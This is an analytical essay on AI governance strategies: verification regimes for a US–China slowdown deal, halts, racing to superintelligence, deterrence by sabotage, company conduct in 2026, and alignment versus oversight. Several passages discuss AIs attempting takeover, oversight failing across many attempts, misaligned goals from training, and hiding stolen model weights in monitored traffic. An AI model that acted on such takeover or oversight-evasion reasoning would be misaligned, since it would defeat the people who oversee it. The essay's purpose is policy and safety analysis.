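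The *AI 2040 transparency plan* divides these sites into two types. Inference data centres run approved models for customers, and only the models' output may leave. Research data centres train new models and are much more dangerous, because an intelligence explosion could start there. American and Chinese monitors would log everything that happens in the research centres. Code, experiments and the AIs' written reasoning would be open to anyone who asked, but the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would stay inside.

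Research sites could send out only about one megabyte per second, to prevent theft of the weights. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection could take a two-terabyte model (an illustrative size) in about 23 days. Alexander says such a theft would take decades, so he must be assuming far larger models or a thief who can use little of the connection. The second assumption is reasonable, because everything sent out also goes into a public archive, and a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary traffic. A thief who could hide them in 1 percent of that traffic would need more than six years to take this model.

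*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way for inspectors to check that a data centre's computers are running an approved model and not secretly training a new one. Devices would tap the data centre's internal network and record the traffic between machines. The system would take a digital fingerprint of each record so that later changes are detectable. Inspectors would then choose records at random and rerun the computations on isolated computers to see whether the results match.

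Random checks can work even when they cover very little. Suppose inspectors rerun one record in a thousand, and a secret training run requires 5,000 false records. The chance that they miss every one is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 percent. (Both figures are illustrative.)

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Alexander thinks it could be ready in one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. If Kokotajlo is right about 2028, governments would need to start this work well before the deal.

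### What a hidden project could do

Checks on known data centres don't cover chips nobody has found. The scenario estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. In the branch where China cheats, it hides the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research, so the hidden project has one two-hundredth of the computing power that open research had.

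One reader was baffled that the hidden project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence when open racing would have taken about one more year. The authors answer that computing power largely determines the speed of AI research, but the length of the delay depends on how strongly it does so. As an illustration, if speed rises in proportion to computing power, the hidden project would take 200 years to do one year of the leaders' work. If speed rises with the square root of computing power, it would take 14 years, and with the cube root, about six. The authors' estimate of more than a decade is plausible, but a modest change in this one assumption could halve it.

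Better algorithms could also close the gap. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a project with one two-hundredth of the computing power could match the original leaders' training runs in less than five years. Ideas leak much more easily than chips, so Plan A's regulators would hold back new algorithms and get most improvements by using more chips.

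The checks do not have to cover ordinary phones and laptops. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organise in secret.

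### The authors' odds

The authors give a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo estimates that even if it does, the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world both adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe.

The plan can still be worth pursuing at those odds. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60 percent without a deal, an illustrative number, and 15 percent with one, which is Kokotajlo's figure. Every 10 percentage points added to the chance of a deal would then lower the overall risk by 4.5 points. Someone who puts the risk without a deal at 5 percent should oppose the plan, because by Kokotajlo's figure it would be more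 dangerous than doing nothing.

### The other lettered plans

The scenario also includes shorter branches in which the president chooses differently. Zvi lists them.

| Plan | Name | Course |
|---|---|---|
| A | Coordinated Slowdown | Make a deal with China |
| B | Fight China | Sabotage rival projects to gain time |
| C | Burn the Lead | Proceed roughly as in *AI 2027*, with a bit more awareness of the danger |
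| D | Race to ASI | Build artificial superintelligence as fast as possible, which is mostly the present course |
| S | Shut It All Down | Stop developing more capable AI |

Plan S has much more in common with Plan A than with Plans B, C and D, which all depend on how far ahead one side is. Plans S and A both need an international agreement and begin by stopping large-scale research. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, considers Plan S much better than B, C or D but worse than A. In his preferred version, the halt lasts at least three to five years, and development then resumes more slowly than under Plan A. MIRI proposes a similar but stricter moratorium, which might last for decades.

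### How long would a deal last?

Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because he doesn't expect any deal to last. He estimates, with wide uncertainty, a 35 to 40 percent risk that a deal will dissolve or be badly weakened within five years, and thinks the two kinds of failure contribute about equally. The history of arms control gives this worry some support. Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

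If the risk is the same every year, Lifland's range equals about 8 to 10 percent a year, since 0.65^(1/5) is about 0.917 and 0.60^(1/5) is about 0.903. The table applies these rates to longer periods.

| Time since the deal began | Chance that it is still in good shape |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 60–65% |
| 10 years | 36–42% |
| 15 years | 22–27% |
| 30 years | 5–8% |

On these numbers, Plan A would probably not last its planned decade intact. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15 percent risk of catastrophe therefore seems low, unless a weakened deal would still help a lot or most failures would come late, after much of the safety work is done. The yearly risk could fall as inspectors gain experience and both governments get used to the arrangement, or rise as AI becomes more valuable to their armies. A ten-year deal would also have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

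### Why not simply stop?

Lifland argues that if a deal will probably fail, people should get as much safety work out of it as they can. Better AI could help with alignment research and government decisions, and researchers could study systems closer to those that might take over. If the deal collapsed after three years, the world would keep the results of that work under Plan A, whereas under Plan S it would have gained time but much less help from AI. Kokotajlo adds that a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, but that a billion trustworthy AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking a hundred times faster, might need only a few years.

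A made-up example shows what this argument depends on. Suppose solving alignment would take 15 years with today's AI. Under Plan S, the deal has to last all 15 years. Under Plan A, better AI triples the pace, so the deal has to last only five years, but building that AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The last column shows Plan A if the better AI doesn't speed up the work.

| Yearly chance that the deal fails | Plan S succeeds | Plan A succeeds, AI triples the pace | Plan A succeeds, AI gives no help |
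|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 24% | 53% | 21% |
| 2% | 74% | 77% | 63% |
| 1% | 86% | 81% | 73% |

At Lifland's failure rate, Plan A is more than twice as likely to succeed as Plan S if AI helps. The two plans are about equal when the yearly chance of failure is 1.6 percent, and Plan S is better below that. Lifland similarly says that if the risk of decline were very low, he would consider the plans close in value and Plan S possibly better. He would still want people to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years because of other dangers, such as pandemics and secret projects.

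Supporters of Plan S dispute both of his assumptions. Some doubt that stronger AI would speed up the work that matters. One critic argues that alignment research depends on rare and exceptional ideas, and that the tasks AI does well, or soon will, are not what holds it back. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people working on alignment with AI to settle on wrong answers, because the right one is probably to give up on superintelligence built with anything like modern methods, and few would listen. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it can contribute to very hard research. But a computer can check a proof, and nobody has a comparable way to check whether an AI is aligned.

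A halt is also simpler. Its rule is roughly that nobody trains a new AI until there is very strong agreement that doing so is a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators have to judge repeatedly whether the next step is safe, while companies press to continue. One critic imagines an Indian company publishing a way to make its model more pleasant to use. The Indian regulator approves it, and then academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, although the standard tests detect no change. Meanwhile, the American regulator is handling complaints about a biased European model, a persuasive Brazilian one and an ocean data centre that harms fish. A dangerous step could easily get through.

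Lifland accepts that Plan A carries a higher risk of accidentally scaling too fast, and that the first phase of Plan S is harder to get wrong. He is less sure which deal would last longer, but guesses Plan A, because better AI could produce tools that stabilise the agreement. He admits that AI progress might also destabilise it. A critic replies that "no new models" is a natural limit for rival governments to keep to, and that once they have gone past it, every later limit looks negotiable.

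Some supporters of a long halt would use the time to make people more intelligent, so that a later generation could handle the problem better. Kokotajlo doubts this would help much within 30 years and points out that smarter people might also race faster.

The disagreement is narrower than the letters suggest. In reply to readers, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. Soares thinks trying Plan A could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. Under both plans, governments would need to locate the chips and stop large-scale research for a while, so people who want a deal can work on those steps together before they agree on what comes next.

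### Should everyone see the algorithms?

Total transparency is the least conventional part of Plan A, which also considers two more secretive alternatives. In one, researchers and inspectors work inside a secure site and publish only edited reports. In the stricter one, they cannot leave the site or send any information out. Plan A very roughly estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total transparency, 47 percent with edited reports, and 14 percent under the strictest rules.

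They accept the extra leakage because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If research stays secret, the only experts who know enough to advise governments work for the companies those governments are trying to regulate. If it's published, academics and rival companies can look for mistakes, and many more people can work on alignment. Openness would also weaken the incentive to race, since a company gains little from a discovery its competitors see at once. Their example is AI that no longer reasons in readable text. Many researchers think readable reasoning helps safety, but each company has a reason to explore alternatives in case its rivals do.

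Some readers think Plan A should restrict what AI researchers can publish. One argues that somebody may discover a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and that Plan A would let that person share it with the whole world. The United States has restricted publication about radar and nuclear weapons for decades, so restrictions on AI research are possible. Kokotajlo replied that they would make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI, though he is open to stricter controls if politicians come to support them.

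Publication is also irreversible, which is in tension with the fourth principle. Governments can't make people forget an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. The authors propose getting progress from chips instead of ideas, but that produces the growing stock of chips that reversibility is supposed to deal with. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, calls that stock "dry tinder". Some critics would therefore limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. One of them calls this variant "Plan A*" and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would leave a smaller stock of chips, but secret projects would benefit more from each new idea.

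The paper mentions two further drawbacks of openness. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they could not hide the results. The leading companies and much of the American government would probably oppose the policy.

### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Alexander thinks China has good reasons to sign. It shares American fears about losing control, and because it is behind, it would benefit from enforced parity. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, answers that Washington might refuse for this same reason, since Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up. A deal that preserved the American lead, however, would look like containment to Beijing. Inspectors can confirm compliance, but they can't settle which country should be ahead. Zvi agrees that terms acceptable to both would be hard to find,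 but notes that many agreements looked impossible until shortly before governments signed them.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related complaint, that Plan A is only half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. The two governments would have to agree on every rise in the capability ceiling, and a deadlock could become a test of which was more willing to threaten the other. *Total research transparency would be nice* gives a more sympathetic account, in which open research is the main way of deciding on rules. Shared evidence would narrow their disagreements, but the two governments could still accept different risks. Kokotajlo doesn't expect a single treaty to settle everything in advance. He compares the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other stayed in constant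 contact. But that alliance had a common enemy and broke down soon after defeating it.

Domestic politics might change the plan before it reached Beijing. A reader of the announcement asked why a president who believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. If AI became the main issue in an election, candidates might compete to offer the simplest solution, which would be to nationalise the companies. Nationalisation would probably make Washington favour secrecy more and wide diffusion less.

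The writer Ramez Naam objects that the controls violate at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches, and calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism. The plan does try to limit surveillance by allowing most commercial use of AI to go unrecorded, although users of the most advanced models would have less privacy. Naam also doubts that AI can improve itself explosively, and that disagreement matters more than the details of any inspection. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology and would be closer to the plan's position if he expected superintelligence in 2030, but he does not know which is true. He suggests that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make them more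 open to a slowdown. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour an agreement about warning signs, because people have carried on despite earlier ones.

The plan has had little visible effect on legislation so far. The AI Kill Switch Act and the stalled Senate proposal for a duty of care would have given the federal government more power over developers, but neither would have set limits jointly with China. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and agree on guidelines for rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo himself now favours having the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, because he thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would slow with it. The steps he supports include chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers,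 and a limit on the share of computing power that companies use for research, for example 20 percent, with the rest serving customers.

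## Can one company or country win by getting there first?

Kokotajlo's preference for regulating American companies first depends on the United States being ahead. Many people in AI companies and in Washington would instead use that lead to build superintelligence before anyone less careful does. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, and the American government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

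The argument runs as follows:

- Somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever any one developer decides.
- Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom defines as enough technological and other superiority to achieve "complete world domination".
- A careful builder would use that power well, or at least better than a reckless or tyrannical one.
- Careful people should therefore try to stay in the lead.

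*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) separates a self-interested version of this argument from a moral one. A government might race because losing would be terrible for its own country. To claim that racing is good for the world, the government must also show that everyone else would be better off if it won. Only the moral version is a theory of victory for humanity, and it depends much more on the winner's character.

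Like Lifland, supporters think better AI helps alignment research, so a leader is well placed to make superintelligence safe. Many also expect AI to speed up AI research, which could turn a small lead into a large one.

### What the winner does about rivals

Finishing first does not make anyone safe for long. If a careful company builds an aligned superintelligence in January and a careless rival is six months behind, the world may have a misaligned one by July. The winner has to use its lead to prevent this.

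The company or country that gets there first could give its safety methods away. If they add little to the cost of a model, rivals have good reason to adopt them, since nobody wants an AI that turns on its owner. The world would then have many aligned AIs, controlled by many different groups. But if the methods make a model much slower or more expensive, rivals in a hurry will leave them out.

It could also try to outgrow everyone else, using its AI to build up industry and defences so fast that a rival's AI never matters. Whether this works also depends on how much safety precautions slow it down. Suppose the winner's AI-run industry is twice the size of its rival's, and the rival's doubles every six months. If precautions lengthen the winner's doubling time to eight months, the rival catches up in two years.

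The leading company could also ask its government to ban rival projects or make them use the same safe methods, but a national law wouldn't bind foreign competitors. It could instead try to disable rival projects through hacking or military force. Such sabotage may be the only option that works against an unwilling foreign government, which could well treat it as an act of war.

### The AI Leviathan

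To make its lead permanent, a winner would have to stop anyone else from ever building a rival. An AI Leviathan would do this by using superintelligence to enforce a monopoly on superintelligence. Convergence Analysis compares this to Bertrand Russell's plan for the American nuclear monopoly, and adds that several powers might also create a Leviathan by agreement.

Bostrom explored the cooperative version in his book *Superintelligence*. Rival states can't rely on a treaty about their vital security unless somebody is strong enough to enforce it, and he thought such an enforcer would have to be a singleton. But he was imagining states that might already be superintelligent, which would greatly improve their chances of designing an enforcer that served every party with a say in it. A company that had just won a race would have less help and less time, and it wouldn't have to give anyone else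 a say.

People deciding whether to build a Leviathan should compare its chance of success with a moratorium's. Convergence instead suggests that a Leviathan isn't worth building if the first very powerful AI is more likely to have dangerous goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 40 percent chance of having dangerous goals and a moratorium has a 30 percent chance of success. The Leviathan fails Convergence's test, yet its chance of success could be as high as 60 percent, twice the moratorium's, depending on how its owners behave.

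In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond treats the Leviathan as a danger. He asks readers to imagine cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could get used to having no privacy or build impenetrable walls, or the state could inspect everyone's glasses. Hammond thinks AI will force similar choices in much of life, because it can extract so much information about people from their faces, voices and ways of walking. If the state does all the policing, the result could be a global singleton that keeps order through total surveillance. If the state can't keep up, it may collapse, leaving private companies and gated cities to provide security.

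Hammond hopes for something in between. In the second essay of the Foundation for American Innovation series, he borrows the image of a "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. He argues that governments can stay inside it by adopting AI themselves and giving up the functions AI makes obsolete. Hammond calls this alternative "a constrained AI Leviathan", and Convergence calls it a "bounded leviathan". *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) recommends privacy-enhancing technology, human oversight inside government agencies and new forms of citizen participation. Such measures might restrain a government at home, but they leave open how it would stop a foreign rival from building superintelligence, which is the reason a first mover would want a Leviathan.

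### How far ahead is far enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose writing has reportedly influenced Washington, predicts that once superintelligence exists, "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two conditions for such dominance. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep pace with gradual gains, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

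Defeating nuclear deterrence is a very high bar. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that the winner would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold. Suppose a rival can launch 300 warheads and the winner's defences stop each one 99 percent of the time. The chance that none gets through is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, the defences would have to stop each warhead about 99.98 percent of the time. (These figures are illustrative and assume that each interception is independent.)

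The winner might find it easier to destroy the warheads before launch or disrupt the orders to fire them. Defenders adapt slowly, since even modest modifications to American warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). A country whose AI greatly accelerated its research could find weaknesses faster than its rivals could fix them.

Even then, a small lead might not be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through numbered levels. Level 30 may well give its owner dominance over a country at level 15, but that doesn't mean it would give dominance over one at level 29. Robotics has progressed more slowly than software, so the leader might also have to wait for factories to build the weapons its AI designs.

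Rivals can also erase a lead by stealing the leader's models. A common scale for AI security has five levels, and only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that the intrusion had not exposed model weights and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

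If leads are short and easy to steal, coming second is much less frightening because the loser could catch up. But the winner would also never be far enough ahead to start putting the world in order. Doubts about decisive advantage therefore weaken both the case for racing and the hope of winning.

### Why rivals might attack first

Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that the assumptions behind a race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner power over every other country, those countries have reason to attack before anyone finishes it. They might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A game is weak evidence about real governments, but the incentive to attack is clear. Chinese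 and Russian planners can read Amodei's essays, in which he writes of using AI to secure "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic of nuclear deterrence into a formula, to show how a race differs. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of attacking in either case. An attack breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which means

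V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker would lose 1,000 units if the enemy retaliated and 10 units from carrying out the strike. If the strike has a 10 percent chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth 9,100 units to justify it. If AI that can find submarines raises that chance to 90 percent, a prize of about 122 units is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that even the suspicion of such a capability could push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert.

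Waiting protects the follower much less in a race to superintelligence than in a nuclear standoff. If the leader succeeds, the follower may no longer be able to retaliate, and if the leader loses control of its AI, the follower suffers the catastrophe too.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons rivals might not attack the leader. Rivals might not understand the implications of superintelligence, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the leader would have no need to hurry. The leader might hide its project, but rivals could notice the construction, power use and movements of researchers. Or rivals might hold off because they expect to win, but a race that close leaves little time for safety. Better security would help protect the lead from spies, but it would also give rivals more reason to use force.

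#### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has little reason to try. Barnett and Scher describe escalating responses, from measures such as cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a model to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

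For this to work, rivals have to see a bid coming. A missile launch is obvious, whereas a better algorithm may look like nothing from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the difficulty is bigger than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. False alarms would be dangerous too. Suppose there are 20 large AI projects in the world and one real bid for dominance every ten years. An intelligence service that catches 95 percent of real bids and wrongly suspects 2 percent of harmless projects each year would raise about four false alarms for every true one. (These figures are again illustrative.)

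Wildeford also argues against this kind of deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them. The practical question is then how to make these threats less likely to start a war. Barnett and Scher point out that states can increase their ability to see and disrupt each other's projects. Some of this would require the kind of monitoring that Plan A proposes.

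Deterrence by sabotage doesn't help a company or country that hopes to win, because when it works, it stops anyone from getting far enough ahead to build superintelligence. If it fails, the leader may face a war before it has a superintelligence to use in it.

### Is racing still the rational choice?

Supporters of racing often call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. The table gives one country's payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the pro-racing view. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters much.

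| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 |

The dispute is whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, racing alone is worse, because the racer still risks a war, an AI it can't control and a coup at home.

In that case, a country needs only a little trust in the other to justify holding back. If the other country holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, q would have to be above one in three. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever q was.

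Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear can still produce a race. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. Inspections that lowered the 20 percent to below 10 would change its mind, even if it learned nothing new about alignment. Racing raises that chance instead because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasise, it makes the other side more likely to race.

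### Who would control the winner?

Suppose the careful leader avoids a war and builds a superintelligence that does what it is told. The few people who give it instructions would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country that the country has over others. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would likewise need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders. They doubt that anyone would work out how to do this during a race, when developers are hurrying and keeping secrets from the public.

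Amadori doubts that the careful people would still be in charge by then. He expects their government to take over the project, probably as a military one, and remove its founders. Even a solid democracy would probably treat it as a national emergency and run it through the military or another part of the executive branch, where oversight is weaker. If the government fails to act, a foreign state may steal the work, or a manipulative executive may take charge. Whoever ended up in control would want to establish a singleton quickly, before anyone could build a rival AI or remove them. With enough AI to watch every person all the time, a dictator might never face a successful revolt.

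The main reply is that somebody will win anyway, and some winners would be worse than others. A democracy with courts, elections and a free press is less likely to produce a permanent tyranny than an existing dictatorship is. Even if this is true, it may not justify joining the race. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful winner would bring a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and a careless one 60 percent, but that adding another careful competitor would speed everyone up and raise the risk by 5 percentage points whoever wins. Adding that competitor reduces the overall risk only if it has more than a 25 percent chance of replacing a careless winner with a careful one. The reply also depends on the assumption that a race is unavoidable, and a race becomes more likely as more people act on that assumption.

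### How the leading companies behaved in 2026

A responsible leader could do some good without dominating anyone. It could set norms for the industry and use some of its lead to delay a model until its safeguards were better. Events in 2026 give some idea of whether the leading companies do this.

Their leads were short. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index, five points above the previous best, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the recent pace. Eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied it. Fable did considerably better on tasks from Epoch's own work, so the size of a lead depends partly on the test. Companies also hold back stronger models, which outsiders can't compare.

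Anthropic did use some of its lead in April. Because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged the model's ability to exploit software flaws to be about seven months ahead of the trend. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This is a good example of the theory in practice, but it gained only about two months, and making a superintelligence safe could easily take longer.

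The companies' attempts to set norms were modest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic also circulated an AI bill in Congress that safety advocates considered weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A leading company that wanted the government to stop careless rivals would presumably ask for stronger powers.

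Some people who worked on safety at these companies lost confidence in them. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, the person who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 9 October it announced that it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, while OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

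Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. But under the first-mover strategy, the public has to trust a company's judgement about when to stop, and employees who can object without losing their jobs are one of the few checks on that judgement. Yoshua Bengio went further and urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If many did, the people who remained would probably be less cautious, though the companies would find it harder to claim to be the careful ones.

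In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low as of July. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance weakens as Anthropic builds the more capable models it would need to win.

The US government has also begun to act somewhat as Amadori expects. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.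 In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings.

This shows that a company can lose control over the release of its best models at short notice, well before it has anything like a superintelligence. It doesn't amount to a seizure, and a government that can hold back a dangerous model might make everyone safer. But a careful company's plan for winning has to include an equally careful government.

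## Would trustworthy AI be enough?

Any plan that ends with somebody building superintelligence, whether under a treaty or ahead of everyone else, depends on people being able to trust what they have built. The two remaining survival stories give different reasons for that trust: alignment, in which powerful AIs don't want to destroy humanity, and oversight, in which people catch and stop any that do. A shop relies on something like alignment when it hires honest cashiers, and on oversight when it counts the tills every night. Most developers want both, but the two fail in different ways.

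### AI that has no wish to harm people

Alignment in this sense is a weaker requirement than the word suggests. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AIs don't have to be moral saints for people to survive them, because indifference to people would be enough. For example, an AI might care only about obscure mathematics, or it might leave Earth to explore space.

They doubt that indifference would last. Developers want AI workers that advance the interests of the companies using them, often at other people's expense, so AIs learn in training to take sides in human conflicts. Even an AI with harmless interests would compete with people for energy and computers, and might resist their attempts to control it. A developer whose AI flew off into space would have nothing to sell, so it would build another that it could put to work. This last point is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend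 on guessing what AIs will want. The argument about companies is weaker, since human employees also work for rival firms without becoming enemies of humanity.

The methods for giving AI models goals are also crude. In the best-known one, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. But people can reward only what they can judge, and a model that answers well in training may have learned goals that make it act very differently in unfamiliar situations.

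### Why oversight may not last

Oversight doesn't require an AI to have particular goals, but it has to work every time. Each safeguard depends on something that can fail. A human supervisor can miss a warning, a shutdown switch can break, and a programmer can make a mistake in the monitoring code.

Small chances of failure matter because the safeguards would have to work so often. Suppose, for illustration, that ten AIs a year make a serious attempt to take over. That comes to 30,000 attempts in 3,000 years. For people to have a 95 percent chance of stopping them all, each attempt could have no more than about a 1 in 585,000 chance of succeeding. The later attempts would also come from much more capable systems.

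AI can also become more dangerous for a while when a new generation has an ability that the old safeguards cannot handle. Suppose this happens in one year out of every 50, with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in that year and no risk in the other 49. Over 3,000 years, there would be 60 dangerous years and about a 45 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues add that safe periods tend to bring about their own end, because researchers go on making systems more powerful while they behave well, and may be able to gain a lot of power by giving up a little control.

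The natural reply is that AI can also do the safety work. If each generation improves the safeguards faster than it adds to the danger, the total risk may stay small however many generations follow, as it does when the yearly risk Ord describes falls fast enough. Cappelen and his co-authors answer that even if safety outpaces danger most of the time, people could still die in one of the exceptions.

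That answer assumes that the dangerous periods stay about as dangerous as they were at first. Better safety research might make them shorter and less dangerous, but nobody has evidence either way. Still, planning to contain hostile superintelligences for thousands of years would be unwise. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) predicts that control will become infeasible once systems are capable enough.

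Oversight is more promising as a temporary measure. It could keep the first dangerous systems in check while people use them to work out how to align later ones. If oversight had to last only five years, with the same ten attempts a year, missing an average of one attempt in about 975 would still leave a 95 percent chance of stopping them all. Engineers sometimes meet standards that demanding.

### Catching mistakes and trying again

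Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes how a developer might build an aligned system without first understanding alignment. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The developer trains a model by ordinary methods and audits it at several points, using many techniques in parallel, some to test its behaviour and others to examine its internal workings. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the probable cause, rewinds the training to before the problem arose, and retrains with a change. Once a version passes, the developer releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it, ready to rewind again if new warning signs appear.

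The proposal rests on four premises:

- Detection is feasible. If an early AGI is misaligned enough to do irreversible harm, some known technique could reveal this beforehand.
- Alignment is not trivial, so ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned system.
- Alignment is achievable with roughly the methods developers already have, at least under good conditions.
- Theory will not arrive in time. Nobody will soon understand misalignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt will work.

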